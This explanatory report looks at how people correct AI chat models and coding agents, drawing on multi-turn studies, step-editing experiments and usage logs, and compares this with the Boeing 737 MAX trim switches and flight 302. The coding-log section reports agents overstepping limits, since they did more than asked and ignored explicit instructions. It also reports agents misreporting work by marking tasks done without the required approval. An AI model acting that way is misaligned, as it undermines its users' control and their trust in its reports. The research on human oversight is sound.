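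A chat model normally has no separate memory of the conversation, so the product resends the earlier messages and answers with each new message. When a user types a correction, the model receives the original request, the wrong answer and the correction, and has to work out which parts still apply. When the user edits the original request instead, the model receives the improved request without the wrong answer, so that answer can't influence the new reply.

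*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asked for code that used UMAP, a method for mapping complex data, and three messages later asked for another method, t-SNE, instead. The model carried over a setting from its UMAP code and introduced a bug. Without the earlier answer in its input, it wrote the t-SNE code correctly.

An AI judge found errors or habits carried over in this way in about 14 percent of 729 replies that GPT-5.2 wrote in real conversations. Huang and colleagues then took the 96 cases of the three most common kinds and replaced the earlier answers with unrelated text of the same length. The judge found the problem in none of the new replies. This rules out input length as the sole cause, but it doesn't show that the new replies were good, since a model is unlikely to repeat a false claim that is no longer in its input.

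### How much models lose over several messages

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when a user gives a request in pieces. It split up 600 complete instructions for six kinds of task: writing code, querying databases, calling software functions, solving arithmetic problems, describing tables and summarizing documents. One problem asks how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready, then reveals at most one more fact per message. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting may say three hours and later have to correct this to five.

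The experiment covered 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations. Average performance fell from 90 percent with the full instruction to 65 percent with the split one. The average loss was 39 percent relative to each model's own score on each task. Models kept 95 percent of their performance when they received all the pieces as a list in one message, so the wording of the pieces did not cause the drop.

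Most of the loss came from inconsistency. The models' best runs were only 16 percent worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between their best and worst runs grew by 112 percent. Models often answered too early, filled the gaps with assumptions, and then relied on those answers. The scoring even favoured the split conversations, because each got credit for the best of its answers, while a model with the full instruction had only one try (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026, conference version).

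A smaller test comes closer to the choice between correcting and editing. At the end of a split conversation, the simulated user restated every requirement in one message. This raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, but GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received the same list in a new conversation. For GPT-4o mini, the three scores were 50.4, 66.5 and 84.4. Restating every requirement recovered only about half of the loss while the old answers were still in the conversation. Laban and colleagues advise users to have the model list all their requirements, then start a new chat with that list. This removes the old mistakes, but also any good work that the user doesn't copy across.

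The simulated users only added information and never told a model that it was wrong, so the study is indirect evidence about corrections. It also left out creative writing. Two models showed no clear loss on a translation task that they could complete a few sentences at a time.

### Tests on newer models

According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the test on newer models and found that accuracy fell by 33 percent, compared with 39 percent in the earlier test. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20 percent.

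Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a similar comparison in which GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4. To test whether the models' own earlier answers caused the drop, they replayed the recorded user messages but replaced one earlier answer at a time with the word "Acknowledged". In 48.4 percent of 157 failed conversations on tasks with a right or wrong result, replacing a single answer could turn the failure into a success.

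That figure overstates the effect of replacing any single answer, because most conversations had several answers that could be replaced and a rerun can succeed by chance. To account for chance, the researchers also replayed 40 conversations with the smaller model Qwen3-14B without changing the answer. Compared with these replays, replacing the answer still improved results by an average of 8.5 points. Of 219 replacements, 57 improved the result, 127 made no difference and 35 made it worse.

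Replacing an answer helped about as much whether it came early in the chat or just before the final request. If users can edit only their latest message, as in ChatGPT in spring 2026, they can't remove a much earlier mistake that still affects the AI's answers.

### Could better models remove the problem?

Researchers disagree about the cause. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total over many turns and inserted wrong totals into the history. The more errors the history contained, the more new errors the models made, and larger models were no less affected. If reruns in the same conversation lowered q, the chance of getting each step right, from 0.95 to 0.9, completing the ten-step task by restarting would take an average of 21.5 steps instead of 16.7.

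In that experiment, Qwen3 models that reason before answering were unaffected even when every earlier total was wrong. But in the split conversations, the reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much performance as the other models. The tasks may explain the difference. The running-total task had exact instructions, while the split requests left gaps for models to fill, and the reasoning models' longer replies left more room for assumptions.

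*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes models' worse performance in multi-turn conversation to misunderstanding what users want, not to a lack of ability. It reports that performance recovers significantly when a second component rewrites vague messages as explicit instructions. If that is right, editing a request would help partly because the user can state it more clearly.

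Training can also close most of the gap. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, trained small models to answer a request split across several messages as they would answer the same request in one message. The models reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. If this works equally well for large models, lingering mistakes will become a weaker argument for editing controls. But users would still lose good work whenever they had to restart because of an agent's error.

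### What an edit throws away

Removing old answers can do harm too. When Li and colleagues replaced all the earlier answers in a conversation, they fixed 51 percent of the failures but broke 15 percent of the successes. The harm was greatest in coding, probably because later code builds on earlier code.

Editing an earlier message to return to the first wrong step (the middle method in the cost calculation) carries a similar risk, because good later answers don't carry over to the new branch. Users can recover those answers only if they can return to the old branch. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) offers an open-source tool for branching, modelled on the version control that programmers use for code.

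Summarizing a conversation doesn't fully remove a mistake. Claude Code's rewind menu can summarize messages, but according to Anthropic, the originals stay in the session transcript and Claude can still refer to them. Summarizing also doesn't change any files, so if the agent has already written its mistake into one, the user has to correct that file separately.

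## What do experiments and usage logs show about correcting AI step by step?

The spreadsheet experiment by Sabouri and colleagues is the most direct test so far of whether people who can correct a single step need less effort than people who can only re-prompt. With step-level controls, participants wrote much shorter corrections, could explain more of the agent's work and felt more in control, but they completed about the same share of the task as they did without the controls. Logs of real use, nearly all from programmers, show how often people want to correct an agent without giving up on the task, but they can't show what would happen if such controls were missing.

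### The spreadsheet experiment

Sixteen people aged 21 to 31 took part, of whom twelve were graduate students and four worked in financial analytics. Each did one task with PISTA and one with the simpler version, in varying order. The tasks came from questions on Excel forums. One used the sales workbook, and the other involved looking up prices, summarizing costs and colouring cells according to a rule. The researchers scored each task's five requirements separately.

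| Average per session | With PISTA's controls | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Share of requirements met | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Issues found | 2.12 | 1.75 |
| Prompts sent | 3.18 or 2.19 | 4.00 |
| Words per prompt | 12.9 | 27.6 |
| Points made when explaining the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

People met about half of the requirements with either version. With only 16 people and widely varying scores, the study could easily have missed a true difference of one requirement in either direction, so the result doesn't prove that the controls have no effect on quality. The calculation in the previous section would also predict equal success with less typing if people overlook the same share of errors with both versions.

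The difference in issues found is weaker evidence than it looks, because the counts include problems the software flagged and Sabouri and colleagues don't report the difference as statistically significant. Several participants said PISTA had helped them catch errors they would otherwise have missed. Five of them credited the list of open decisions that appears before the agent starts, so this benefit came at least partly from planning, before there was any step to correct.

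People sent fewer prompts with PISTA than the average of 4.00 they sent without the controls, but the paper gives two averages for PISTA, 3.18 and 2.19, and doesn't explain the discrepancy. One of its charts separates ordinary prompts from edits, so the two figures may count edits differently. Prompts were also shorter with PISTA, averaging 13 words instead of 28, because people could point to a step and didn't have to restate the whole task. Even at the higher count, people wrote about 41 words per session instead of 111.

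Besides typing, PISTA's users had to read explanations and click through the steps, and the paper gives no completion times. In the earlier trial, participants found it disruptive when the agent split its work into too many small steps. They also still had to work out how to phrase a correction. Sabouri and colleagues think this is most of the remaining difficulty, since the interface already shows people where to make the change.

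To measure understanding, the researchers had participants explain aloud what the agent had done and why, and counted each mention of a step, a reason, a formula, an error or a specific cell. People made about one and a half times as many of these mentions after using PISTA. Without the controls, they talked mostly about what had gone wrong. The measure is somewhat biased towards PISTA, because its side panel had just shown people many of the formulas and reasons that were counted.

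Participants also rated PISTA higher for control over the agent, and 12 of the 16 said it gave them a stronger sense of owning the result. One described the simpler version as a black box that did whatever it wanted.

### Was it the editing that helped?

PISTA adds pauses, explanations, formulas, suggestions and branches at once. Any of these could have produced the better explanations or the stronger feeling of control, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of being able to edit a step. To isolate it, researchers would need to compare PISTA with a version that pauses and explains in the same way but only lets users continue or stop.

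Usage counts for each feature are weak evidence at best. Fifteen of the 16 participants used branching, typically three times in a session. Ten used the explanations, nine used the list of planned actions and six used the display of formulas. Because edits can create branches, the branching count probably reflects editing too. It suggests that people wanted to change things and compare the outcomes, but it doesn't indicate whether doing so improved their work.

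An older experiment comes closer to comparing editing with re-prompting. In *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024), Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues broke data analysis into steps and assumptions that users could edit. According to Sabouri and colleagues, users felt significantly more in control when they did this than when they re-prompted the whole task. The finding again concerns perceived control, so it doesn't show whether their analyses were better.

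Other systems let users edit an AI agent's plan before it starts work. Cocoa, a 2024 research system, shows the plan as a list of steps that users can reorder, rewrite or delete. Magentic-UI, from 2025, presents its plan in ordinary language, and users can change it before the agent starts and while it works. Such plans let people correct a misunderstanding before the agent acts on it.

But users have to recognise the misunderstanding first. Sabouri and colleagues report that *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) found that plausible but flawed plans easily misled people. This could happen in the sales workbook. "Remove duplicate entries" looks like a sensible step, but it doesn't specify whether the agent will treat "Acme" and "ACME" as the same customer. The user would probably notice only after seeing the formula or the result. An editable plan is therefore a poor replacement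 for controls that work later in the task, and a user who has approved a plan may be less inclined to look for faults in later steps.

### When people accept, repair or try again

Trinh and colleagues recorded which kind of correction people chose when they had several options. Eight people tried their sketch-animation tool and made 16 animations with the AI's help. For each animation, they judged two proposals, one for grouping the pen strokes and one for the objects' movements, or 32 proposals in all.

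Participants accepted 27 of the 32 proposals immediately. Of the other five, they repaired two by hand, regenerated one twice, and regenerated two before finishing them by hand. Participants said they asked for a new proposal when the problem was easy to describe but tedious to fix, such as an object moving in the wrong direction. They made small repairs themselves because it was quicker and because regenerating might have spoiled parts that were already right. If they had only been able to accept or regenerate, they could not have made the hand edits they used in four of the five corrections.

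The 27 accepted proposals were not all correct. Some participants accepted a small flaw because fixing it wasn't worth the wait, and some preferred an unexpected movement to the one they had imagined. Five of the eight participants made a correction at some point. A product team that saw only the 84 percent acceptance rate might conclude that hardly anyone needed the repair tools, although most of the group had used them or asked for a new proposal.

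The AI also saved a lot of time, despite pausing between steps. People took a median of 72 seconds to prepare an animation with it, including all their checking and correcting, compared with 233 seconds by hand. However, Trinh and colleagues didn't test a version that produced the whole animation in one go, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pauses themselves helped.

Beginners using commercial agents had more trouble. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, 31 people tried OpenAI's Operator and Manus, two general-purpose agents, on tasks such as planning a holiday or making slides. Some typed only the first step, meaning to give the next one later, but the agent treated that step as the whole task and went ahead. This was one way participants came to feel trapped. After a poor first result, several thought it would be faster to start again than to ask for changes. One participant felt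 that the agent took longer to remove a block of text from a slide than it had taken to create the seven other slides.

Several users wanted controls they couldn't find, such as a pause button. Others wanted to edit the slides directly because they knew they wanted "better images" but didn't know how to write an instruction precise enough for the agent.

Yet Operator and Manus both let users take over the computer, and Manus also accepted new messages while it was working. Some participants didn't notice that they could send messages, or feared that doing so would make Manus lose its progress. When Operator prompted people to take over and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they were supposed to make the slides themselves. One compared it to giving someone a job and having it thrown back. Explaining the existing controls would have helped these users more than adding new ones.

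Participants also rated Manus more usable than Operator on the slide task (90.6 versus 69.8 out of 100), even though they found Manus's intermediate work harder to edit. Manus made better slides, and presentation websites often blocked Operator. People may accept work that is hard to edit when the first draft is good, at least on a simple task in their first hour with an agent. The study didn't compare these agents with a more controllable one, so it doesn't show how much better participants would have done with it.

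### How often programmers correct their agents

Experiments show how people use the controls researchers give them. To see how much programmers correct agents in their own work, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected nearly 18,000 sessions for *SWE-chat* from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. The figures on intervention come from the Claude Code sessions and count turns, each made up of a user's message and the work the agent does in response.

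Users interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns. In 45.7 percent, they let it finish and then pushed back by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting that the result was broken. They pushed back about as often when the agent wrote all the code as when it wrote only part of it. Claude Code stopped to ask the user a question in only about 3 percent of turns.

Users often interrupt an AI agent to correct it. In one session, a programmer asked for a change to a README file, the text that introduces a software project, and the agent began running installation commands instead. The programmer interrupted it and repeated the request word for word. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32 percent of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, and changed their requirements in another 5 percent. In 14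 percent, they had received enough help to continue alone or wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 17 percent they found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Claude classified the interruptions, and Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying conversations to check its classifications.

Claude Code can write a plan before carrying it out, and programmers were also especially likely to interrupt it between the two steps. Leaving planning mode accounts for only 0.1 percent of the agent's actions, but it was the last action in 14.7 percent of the turns that users interrupted. Baumann and colleagues infer that many people read the plan and redirect the agent before it changes any code. This is some evidence that people use editable plans outside the laboratory, though it doesn't show whether they catch the plausible mistakes that misled people in *Plan-Then-Execute*.

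The 45.7 percent figure for pushback includes changes of mind, such as "on second thought, skip the tests", as well as complaints about errors. It is also an estimate, because a language model classified the messages, and its labels matched those of human experts on 79 of 100 test messages. If 21 percent of its labels across the dataset were wrong, all in the same direction, the true figure could be as low as 25 percent or as high as 67 percent. Even 25 percent would be several times the rate of interruptions. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) quotes similar figures of 5 percent for interruptions and 41 percent for pushback, from an earlier, smaller release of the dataset.

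A larger problem is that the logs omit sessions in which programmers throw away everything the agent wrote, because nothing from those sessions is saved to the project. The logs therefore understate how often people give up. They also come from early adopters working on public code, and about 16 percent of the sessions belong to the company that makes the logging tool.

Most importantly, users pushed back by re-prompting, which many accept-or-abort interfaces also allow. The logs show that users often want to change part of an agent's work, but not how well they would have made those changes with localized edits, or how much worse they would have done without a way to steer.

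Programmers can also open the files and change them, a control that users of many AI products lack. In the sessions where Baumann and colleagues could trace the code, 59.4 percent of the lines that agents wrote survived into the version the user saved. Users deleted about 30 percent, and the agents rewrote most of the rest. Some of those deletions presumably followed a rejected approach, but users still usually accepted part of the agent's work. Keeping only part of the result is harder when an agent has booked a trip or sent a set of emails.

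### What happens after the correction

Pushback is only useful if it changes something. Tang and colleagues looked for such changes in 20,574 sessions, of which 5,785 came from the earlier SWE-chat release, so the two sets of evidence overlap. They used a language model to search the logs for episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer asked for or meant, and the developer objected. After a second check for unsupported claims, 16,118 episodes remained.

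Only 9.33 percent of them ended with a visible resolution. In 91.49 percent of those, the agent fixed the problem after explicit pushback. The developer took over in 5.52 percent, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99 percent.

An episode was counted only if a developer objected, so the count misses most mistakes that agents noticed and fixed first. The high share of fixes that needed pushback is therefore partly a result of the method and doesn't show that agents rarely correct themselves. About 8.5 percent of all episodes show both a correction and a successful fix, but the others did not necessarily fail. For most of them, the log doesn't show whether the correction worked, because developers are more likely to report that something is still broken than to confirm that it now works, and many simply move on to the next task.

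Some of the failures show that telling an agent what to do can be a weak way to correct it. In 38 percent of episodes, the agent had broken an explicit instruction. Agents kept asking for confirmation after developers told them not to, or marked tasks as done without the required approval, sometimes after repeated complaints. The share of such episodes grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although the overall rate of objections per turn fell. A second instruction in the same chat may not work any better, whereas editing the file directly works whether or not the agent follows instructions.

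When the agent did more than the developer had asked for, developers took over in 13.33 percent of the episodes that ended in a visible resolution, the highest rate for any type of failure. Tang and colleagues suggest that clicking an undo button is easier than describing in a prompt which changes to reverse. Developers also took over more often in code editors, where the files are open in front of them, than in terminals (7.31 percent of visible resolutions against 3.02 percent). The two groups used different agents for different kinds of work, so the interface may not be the reason. Most manual repairs are also missing from the logs, because a developer who fixes a line without mentioning it leaves no trace in the chat.

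### How experience changes the way people intervene

Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without asking for any approval in about 20 percent of their sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40 percent. But the more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for people who had used the product around ten times.

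Anthropic explains this as a change in how people supervise the agent. Beginners approve each action, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, steering partly replaces permission prompts as users gain experience, and the decline in manual approval alone would not show how removing both controls would affect experienced users.

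Experienced users may interrupt more often for reasons other than better oversight. A user who approves every action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, which doesn't count as an interruption. If that user then turns the prompts off, the same refusals may become interruptions. An agent that doesn't wait for approval also does more in each turn, so there is more to interrupt. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start. The figures don't show that experienced users catch more errors or interrupt at the right moments.

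They also date from when Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, automatic approval is now the default on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. A high rate of automatic approval on those plans therefore no longer shows that users chose it.

People may need to intervene less as agents improve. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But in SWE-chat, the rates of interruption and pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, even though coding agents kept improving. This may be because people gave better agents harder work or objected to smaller faults.

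### Results, effort and feelings

The evidence that correcting AI step by step produces better results is still weak. The only controlled comparison of finished work, PISTA's, found almost no difference. In usage logs, however, Baumann and colleagues found 0.15 new security flaws per 1,000 lines when programmers and agents each wrote part of the code, compared with 0.47 when the agent wrote practically everything. The shared sessions also cost less, at a median of $0.92 per 100 lines compared with $2.71.

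But these programmers chose how to work with the agent. They may have left it alone on throwaway projects where security mattered little, and taken part where they knew the code well. The cost figures also leave out time spent writing code outside the session. An experiment that randomly gave programmers an agent with or without editing and steering could settle much of this, but none of these studies included one.

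Tang and colleagues offer a different reason to think that correction protects results. In 90.5 percent of their episodes, the agent's mistake led only to extra work for the developer or a loss of trust. The damage was easy to reverse in another 8.44 percent and hard to reverse in just 11 of the 16,118 episodes. They argue that developers were dealing with the errors before they could spread. That is plausible, but the logs can't show what would have happened if nobody had objected.

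The evidence on effort is better, at least for the work of making a correction. People wrote less than half as many words per prompt with PISTA, and Trinh and colleagues saw people make repairs by hand when that was quicker than asking again. Whether step-level controls save time over a whole task is unknown. Checking takes time even when everything is right, and corrections add more. In the animation study, people spent a median of 93 seconds on a path they changed and 37 seconds on one they accepted, though some of that gap is presumably because the changed paths were harder.

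The most consistent benefit is that people feel more in control, as they did with PISTA and with the editable analysis steps of Kazemitabaar and colleagues. In the animation study, people felt about as much in control when the AI made the proposals (median rating 6.0 out of 7) as when they did everything by hand (5.5). Feeling in control is weak evidence of effective control, since people can also feel in control of a setting that does nothing. In these three systems, though, the edits did change the output, so the feeling had some basis.

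Participants trusted PISTA more than the simpler agent, but the study doesn't show whether that trust was well-founded. Sabouri and colleagues think it was, because participants had seen the evidence for each step, but didn't measure whether participants trusted correct steps more than wrong ones. Participants met only about half of the requirements with either version, and one said they had checked PISTA's work less thoroughly because they trusted it more. If others do the same, a control that makes mistakes easier to correct could also make people less likely to look for them.

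## What happened when pilots and drivers lost partial overrides?

When Boeing designed the 737 MAX, it removed a partial override that let pilots switch off one automated function and keep the rest. This left the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 with a much weaker way to undo the effects of the software fault that preceded their crash in 2019, though it did not cause the fault. Passengers in driverless taxis have even less control than those pilots had, yet the taxis crash less often than human drivers. The effect of losing an override depends on who is in charge, what they can do and how often the automation fails.

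### Two switches on the Boeing 737

The horizontal stabilizer is the small wing at an aircraft's tail. Changing its angle, which pilots call trimming, raises or lowers the nose without anyone having to hold the control column. On a 737, an electric motor moves the stabilizer on command from the flight computers or from thumb switches on the pilots' control wheels. Pilots can also move it by hand with a separate cockpit wheel connected to the tail by cables.

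Two cutout switches between the pilots' seats block electric commands to the motor. On earlier 737s, according to the FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator, the switch labelled "main" blocked the thumb switches and the one labelled "auto" blocked the computers, so a pilot could stop the automatic trim and still use the thumb switches. On the MAX, Boeing wired the two cutout switches in series, as a primary and a backup. Setting either one to "cutout" disconnects both the automatic trim and the thumb switches, so the pilots have only the hand wheel, according to the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019).

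For the Seattle Times report *Boeing altered key switches in 737 Max cockpit*, Baker and Gates (2019) compared flight manuals and asked Boeing about the change. Boeing replied that its procedure for a runaway stabilizer, one that moves when it shouldn't, had always required pilots to flip both switches. The new wiring made the switches match the procedure. A veteran 737 test pilot and a spokesman for the Allied Pilots Association couldn't think of a procedure that used only one switch. Boeing had therefore removed a function that was available to pilots but that they had no instructions to use. The FAA's list of differences between the models mentioned only the new labels.

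The MAX also weakened a more instinctive override. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column stops any command that trims the nose down. On the MAX, this does not work while MCAS, new software, is moving the stabilizer.

MCAS lowers the nose when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle, known as a high angle of attack. It acts only when the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. It is meant to make the column harder to pull, as safety rules require at such angles. The FAA explains that pilots usually reach a high angle of attack by pulling the column, so the old feature, which stopped automatic trim when they pulled, would have blocked MCAS just when it was supposed to work. That is a good reason to exempt MCAS, but it meant that pulling the column stopped automatic trim in most situations and did not stop MCAS.

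### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

MCAS had already contributed to the crash of a Lion Air 737 MAX in October 2018. Those pilots apparently didn't know the software existed and never used the cutout switches. Boeing then told airlines to treat a similar fault as a runaway stabilizer, which meant flipping both switches and trimming with the hand wheel.

On March 10, 2019, flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa for Nairobi with 157 people on board. Seconds later, the left angle-of-attack sensor jumped to 74.5 degrees while the right one read about 15. The left reading was wrong, but MCAS used only that sensor. The system first acted about a minute later, once the flaps were up and the autopilot had disconnected.

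The table shows the stabilizer's position from that moment on. A lower number means a stronger nose-down push, and the stabilizer was at 4.6 units before MCAS moved it. The times and positions come from the preliminary report and the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022), whose times differ by a second or two in places.

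| Time (UTC) | What happened | Stabilizer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | MCAS trims nose-down for nine seconds | 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for about two seconds | 2.3 |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS trims nose-down again | 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | The captain trims nose-up for nine seconds | 2.3 |
| About 05:40:38 | The crew flips the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS sends a third command, but the stabilizer doesn't move | 2.3 |
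| 05:41:49 | The first officer tries the hand wheel without success | Drifting towards 2.1 |
| About 05:43:08 | The crew restores electric trim, then trims nose-up twice, briefly | 2.3 |
| 05:43:21 | MCAS trims nose-down for about five seconds | 1.0 |

The cutout switches blocked the third MCAS command, as Boeing had designed them to. But they stopped the stabilizer about halfway between its original position and fully nose-down, and disabled the thumb switches that could have moved it back.

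For the next two and a half minutes, the pilots held the nose up by pulling on the column with an average force of 94 pounds (43 kilograms). The nose rose when both pulled and sank when only one did. The engines stayed near takeoff thrust, and the aircraft passed its speed limit of 340 knots.

More than a minute after agreeing to the cutout, the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it wasn't, offered to try it by hand, and reported a few seconds later that this didn't work either. The FAA attributes the heavy wheel to the stabilizer's position combined with excessive speed, since both increase the air's force on the tail. The wheel is slow even when it turns freely. One commenter told the FAA that moving the stabilizer one degree takes 15 turns, which would mean about 35 turns to bring it back to 4.6.

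At 05:43:08 the captain said "Put them up", and the cockpit recorder picked up a click like that of the cutout switches. The flight recorder doesn't log their position, but it registers thumb-switch commands only when both cutout switches are in the normal position. It registered two short commands, so the Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau concluded that the crew had restored electric trim.

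That also reconnected MCAS. In the original design, each use of the thumb switches reset the software, which could act again five seconds later if the sensor still showed a high angle. MCAS activated again at 05:43:21. Within 3.5 seconds, the nose went from slightly above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it. The pilots kept pulling, but the aircraft was pointing more than 40 degrees down when the recordings ended, 23 seconds after MCAS activated, and everyone on board died.

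### Would the old switches have saved the flight?

Peter Lemme, a former Boeing flight-controls engineer, told Baker and Gates that if Boeing had kept the earlier wiring, it could have told pilots after the Lion Air crash to flip only the switch for automatic trim and keep trimming with their thumb switches.

The flight data partly support his view. The captain's nine-second correction moved the stabilizer by 1.9 units. At that rate, returning it from 2.3 to 4.6 would have taken about 11 seconds. The crew flew for two and a half minutes with MCAS disconnected, so they had time to spare even if the motor was slower at higher speeds.

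The old wiring would have helped only if the pilots had flipped just one of the two switches. The existing procedure was to flip both, which on an older 737 would also have disabled their thumb switches. They also might not have trimmed for long enough. When they had electric trim again at the end, they made two brief inputs and stopped.

The pilots could also have used the MAX's controls in a different order. A note at the bottom of Boeing's checklist suggested relieving the load with electric trim before flipping the switches. Thumb-switch commands always override the computers, so the captain could have kept trimming until the column felt light. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* quotes the US National Transportation Safety Board as arguing that a crew following the procedure would have done this. That is a lot to expect of two pilots facing repeated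 warnings, when one of them had only 361 hours of flying experience.

Doug Moss, an aviation consultant and former airline pilot, defended the simpler design. He told Baker and Gates that people who are pulling with all their strength to stay alive are bad at diagnosis and need something they can do by instinct. When both switches do the same thing, pilots have less to decide. But on flight 302, using the switches also took away the easiest means of recovery.

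### The other causes

The switches are a small part of the explanation for the two MAX crashes, which killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee (2020) identified MCAS as the key factor in both crashes. The software relied on a single sensor and could act repeatedly. According to AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned*, after the FAA's initial review Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the stabilizer, from roughly 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds.

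The crew lacked information too. Boeing had intended every MAX to show an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but a software mistake limited the alert to aircraft with an optional display. Only about 20 percent of airlines had chosen that display, and Ethiopian Airlines had not. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* lists Boeing's failure to give crews procedures for MCAS among the final report's contributing factors. The high thrust also added to the speed that made the hand wheel so hard to turn.

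Many commenters later asked the FAA to bring back the separate switch functions, and some wanted a dedicated off switch for MCAS. The FAA refused both, reasoning that the new software should make the switches unnecessary for this kind of fault, so pilots would keep their thumb switches. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020) required MCAS to compare both sensors and shut itself off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time. The new version acts only once each time the angle gets too high, and it can't move the stabilizer so far that pilots can't control the nose with the column alone. Pilots who flip the cutout switches still lose electric trim, but they should have far less to correct.

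### Taking over after watching

The captain of flight 302 was flying by hand when MCAS first acted. More often, people take over from automation that has been running for some time, and face the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is the classic account of its causes. A designer who automates the easy parts of a job leaves the operator with the rare and difficult ones. The operator then gets little practice, loses skill, and has to step in after something has gone wrong.

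The operator also needs an up-to-date picture of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that staff at industrial plants came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over from failing automation doesn't get that time. Watching is a poor substitute for taking part, because even motivated people can't pay attention for long to a display where almost nothing happens. Approval fatigue in users of AI agents may be a related problem.

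In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested whether intermediate levels of automation reduce the problem. In a simulated driving task, some participants made route decisions alone, and some received recommendations from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. For others, the system acted with their consent, acted unless they objected, or made every decision itself. Then the system failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

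People took longer to decide after the failure if the system had previously made every decision. The delay was shorter at the intermediate levels of automation. Those who had worked with full automation perceived the basic facts about as well as the others, but were worse at explaining what the facts meant. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was passive processing, meaning that people who only receive a decision think less about the information behind it. The task was simple and the participants were not professional operators, so the size of the effect may differ in a cockpit.

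*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined the results of 18 experiments. More automation improved performance and tended to reduce workload as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation did worse and understood the situation less well. The harm was most likely once a system went from helping people analyse information to selecting actions for them.

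That boundary is awkward for products whose main control is approval. An agent that writes a formula and waits for permission has already selected the action, so its user may have many of the disadvantages of full automation despite making the final decision. A user who chooses the method and lets the agent work out the details is on the safer side of the boundary.

The trade-off may not be universal. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find it among licensed nuclear plant operators in realistic simulators. Their long training and teamwork may protect these operators, but most people who use an AI agent have neither.

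### When partial control confuses people

Keeping more levels of control also burdens the operator, who has to remember which one is active. Mode confusion occurs when an operator thinks the system is in one mode but it is in another. In *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, Sarter and Woods (1995) described how the burden of tracking modes grows as designers add more of them, especially when a system can switch modes without a command from the operator.

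Confusion between two autopilot modes probably contributed to the 1992 crash of an Air Inter Airbus A320 near Strasbourg, which killed 87 people. The same knob set either the angle or the rate of descent, depending on the mode. Investigators thought the crew might have meant to set an angle of 3.3 degrees but instead commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute, which is several times as steep. Both functions were useful, but the two settings looked too similar on the display.

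Partial overrides can also confuse drivers. In many Teslas, turning the wheel cancelled automatic steering but left cruise control on. This is convenient, but a driver who doesn't notice the change may believe the car is still steering. Tesla mentioned this danger in its notice when it recalled about two million cars in December 2023.

Mode confusion is the best argument for Boeing's simpler switches, but designers can also address it by making the current mode more obvious, without removing a function. The MAX still had a hidden mode, because nothing on the column showed pilots that pulling it would not stop MCAS.

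### Tesla's speed setting

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and remains responsible for the car. In earlier versions, the driver could set a maximum speed with a scroll wheel. In version 14, which Tesla began releasing in October 2025, the wheel selected a speed profile instead. Tesla added a slower profile called Sloth to the existing Chill, Standard and Hurry, and soon afterwards a faster one called Mad Max. The software chose the speed based on the profile, the speed limit and the traffic.

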